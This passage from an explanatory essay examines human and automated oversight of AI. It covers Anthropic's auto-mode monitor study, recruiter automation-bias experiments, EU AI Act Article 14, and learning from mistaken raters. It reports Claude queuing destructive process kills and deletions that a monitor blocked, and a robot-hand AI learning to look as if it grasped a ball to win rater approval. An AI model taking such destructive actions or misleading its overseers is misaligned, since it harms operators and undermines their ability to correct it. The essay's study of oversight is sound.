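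If only about eight in a thousand actions are irreversible, a supervisor could ignore most actions and concentrate on those. However, people can reverse a mistake only if they notice it. If nobody notices a wrong figure in a spreadsheet, someone may sign a contract because of it, and the contract is harder to undo. Restricting an AI's permissions also requires someone to predict which types of action are dangerous, though that is easier than predicting how a single attempt will go.

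This approach can also fail when an AI acts quickly. During a long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes in about 2,000 units of running software and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automatic monitor blocked the commands before they ran, but a person who noticed them only after they began would have had little time to prevent the damage.

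### Automatic monitors

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes that incident and directly compares people with the monitor. Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software. It used to ask the user's permission for most commands by default. In "auto mode", a second AI system reviews each command and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible.

The comparison used 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task and approved or rejected commands as they came up. At one point, the researchers replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did not run anything dangerous. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the test was about. Only 143 of them (13.6%) rejected the command, while the monitor blocked it in 937 of the 1,053 cases (89%). The monitor caught 800 that the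 testers had approved, and the testers caught 6 that the monitor had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943, barely more than the monitor alone.

The testers could read the dangerous command on the screen before they decided, so they didn't have to forecast anything. They apparently missed it because they weren't reading closely. They rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of this decline may come from differences between people, since those who click quickly get through more requests. Still, a supervisor who isn't paying attention will gain little from an AI that is easier to predict.

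The comparison calls for some caution. Anthropic sells the product and was explaining why it had changed the default setting. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no files of their own to lose. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the monitor would have blocked for these testers, which matters because a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

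Its data from ordinary use show a similar pattern. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is harder to interpret, because the two sets of sessions may have involved different users and different work.

An automatic monitor can also fail, so someone has to know when to distrust it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The testers' results were poor, but people seem to take more care over larger decisions. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to run a command, but they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work.

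### How users step in

If nearly all the commands are safe, a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. It does show how well someone could score with the constant guess, which here means approving every command without reading it.

Many users have stopped reviewing commands one by one. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (the work between one user message and the next), compared with 5% for new users.

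Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still watch the agent and step in when they need to. That may be right, but users most often interrupted to give Claude missing technical information or corrections (32%), followed by cases where Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Others had enough help already or wanted to do the next step themselves. The data don't show how many harmful actions users foresaw or missed. People who persist for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

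An agent can do some of the forecasting itself by stopping when it is unsure. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Stopping helps only if the agent is unsure about the steps it is likely to get wrong, and Anthropic says that Claude Code may sometimes stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

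In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Users now see fewer approval requests, so they have fewer to approve out of habit. But if the monitor misses a problem, users have to notice it without being prompted.

### When the AI is more reliable than the person

A supervisor may reasonably prefer an AI that fails less often, even if its failures are harder to foresee. Suppose the supervisor prevents every failure they flag and flags failures at the same rates as the Zurich students. Then 46% of the AI's failures and 34% of the human's get through. If the human fails on 10% of attempts and the AI on 5%, failures get through on 3.4% of the human's attempts and 2.3% of the AI's. The AI is safer if it fails less than about three-quarters as often as the human.

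This calculation counts all failures as equally bad, so it can mislead if the AI's rare failures do much more damage. It also assumes that people supervise a reliable AI as attentively as an unreliable one.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested that assumption with 181 professional recruiters. For each of 44 job applications, they decided whether the applicant was good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so each decision had a right answer. Some recruiters got no help, while others got recommendations from an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. Dell'Acqua told recruiters with an AI roughly how accurate it was, and described the perfect one as correct in more than 99% of cases. The first 12 applications were for practice, with feedback, and the table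 shows the results for the other 32. For recruiters with an AI, the figures are the average without one plus the estimated effect of each AI.

| AI's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 20 |
| 75% | 75.4% | 30 |
| 85% | 74.4% | 19 |
| 100% | 84.8% | 19 |

Recruiters did no better with an AI that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate. Those with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, while those with the 75% AI spent ten seconds longer. Dell'Acqua concludes that a very good AI makes people stop paying attention, but the times show a change in behaviour only with the less accurate AI.

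The difference in accuracy between those two groups is also weak evidence. When decisions were scored only as right or wrong, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). It was borderline significant on a score that also included confidence (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis). Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference would replicate, partly because the descriptions of the two AIs differed by only a few words and a number.

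Collins also points out that the 85% AI would have done better without the recruiters, whose changes led to about 11 fewer correct decisions per 100 applications. Recruiters with the perfect AI overruled it often enough to lose about 15 correct decisions per 100. The instructions told those with the 85% AI that its few mistakes were in close calls, but this didn't help them identify which recommendations to reject. Letting people overrule an AI can make decisions worse if they can't tell when it is wrong.

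### Why a better AI can weaken the team

Dell'Acqua's mathematical model shows how this could happen even if supervisors judge an AI perfectly. In the model, a supervisor can accept the AI's answer or spend effort finding the right one. If the effort of checking is a tenth as bad for the supervisor as a mistake, it makes sense to check only when the chance that the AI is wrong is above 10%. With a useless AI, the supervisor checks everything and makes no mistakes. With a fairly good one, they accept many answers that have a 5% chance of being wrong, so some mistakes get through. Decisions are less accurate than with the useless AI, but for the supervisor the effort saved outweighs the harm from the mistakes. An employer who bears the consequences of those mistakes may not think the saved effort is worth it.

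The problem is exaggerated in the model, which is based on the assumption that anyone who makes an effort finds the right answer. But the recruiters who worked without an AI were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

In Qi and Wang's model, workers divide limited time between projects. A more capable AI reduces the time each project needs, so workers can take on more of them. If workers judge the AI correctly, a better AI always increases the number of successful projects. If they overestimate it, they may cut their effort per project so much that, over a certain range, improving the AI reduces the number of successes. If they underestimate it, the number still rises, but more slowly.

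An example with invented figures shows how the same thing could happen in supervision. An AI fails on 10% of tasks and its supervisor misses a fifth of the failures, so failures go uncaught on 2% of tasks. Developers then improve the AI until it fails on 6%. The supervisor now thinks it hardly ever fails, relaxes, and misses half of the failures, so failures go uncaught on 3% of tasks.

Qi and Wang suggest two remedies. A firm can correct workers' beliefs about the AI, which helps most when workers overestimate it, or charge them part of the cost of using it, so that they take on fewer projects and put more effort into each. Qi and Wang derived these results mathematically and haven't tested them on real workers. Correcting beliefs may also not be enough to keep people alert. They cite a model by Bastani and Cachon (2025) in which a more reliable AI makes it harder to use pay to keep people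 vigilant.

### What EU law asks of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight compulsory for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select staff or lenders use to assess credit. Under Article 14, the companies that make these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

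- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults and unexpected performance
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or bring it to a safe stop, for example with a stop button.

When a system identifies someone from a distance by their face or other physical features, at least two competent people must generally confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

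These duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them. They will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* by the law firm White & Case. Systems that are part of other regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2028, when the whole Act takes full effect, according to the updated timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

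Article 14 covers much of what Sterz and colleagues say an overseer needs. A stop button gives overseers the power to intervene, and understanding the system's limits gives them some of the knowledge they need. But Article 14 doesn't specify how many failures an overseer should foresee or catch. A company could provide good instructions, a warning about relying too much on the AI and a working stop button, and its overseers might still miss most of the failures. It's unclear whether regulators would accept this as effective oversight.

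The warning alone probably wouldn't achieve much. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, people with access to AI advice rarely admitted that they didn't know the answer, even when each mistake cost them money.

A company could measure its overseers' performance by planting known failures among their normal cases, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. It should also count how often they stop the system needlessly, since someone who rejects everything would catch every failure. The planted failures have to be about as rare and as hard to spot as real ones, or the company would learn only how people perform when they expect trouble.

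### Learning from people who misjudge an AI

People also influence an AI's behaviour during training, when developers often ask them to rate what the AI has done and then train it to do more of what they liked. If the raters misunderstand what they saw, the AI learns the wrong thing. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) describe an earlier experiment in which an AI was learning to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. The raters, who watched on video, sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of the ball, and their approval taught the AI to put the hand there.

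Lang and Forré propose to estimate what raters believed had happened, and to use their ratings as judgements of that instead. They describe an AI's behaviour by its features, such as "grasps the ball" or "lifts the ball", and assume that

*rating = sum of (how strongly the rater believes each feature is present × how much they value it)*

Suppose a rater gives a video 1 point because they believe the hand grasped the ball, when it was only in front of the ball. Ordinary training would credit the point to being in front of the ball. Someone who knew what the rater believed would credit it to grasping and could train the AI to grasp.

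Suppose the same rater gives 3 points to a second video, where they believe the hand both grasped and lifted the ball. From the two ratings, we can infer that they value grasping at 1 point and lifting at 2. From the second video alone, we would know only that the two values add up to 3. Lang and Forré prove that we can infer people's values completely from their ratings if their beliefs vary enough across the videos to separate all the combinations of features that can occur.

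Nobody has a full list of the features a person thinks in. Lang and Forré show that an approximate list can be enough if a simple mathematical translation turns it into the person's own features and matches what they believe about each video. They suggest building such lists from the internal workings of large AI models but haven't tried this yet.

The method also depends on correctly modeling what the rater believes. If the rater had noticed that the hand was only in front of the ball and had given 1 point for a good start, the correction would wrongly attribute that point to grasping.
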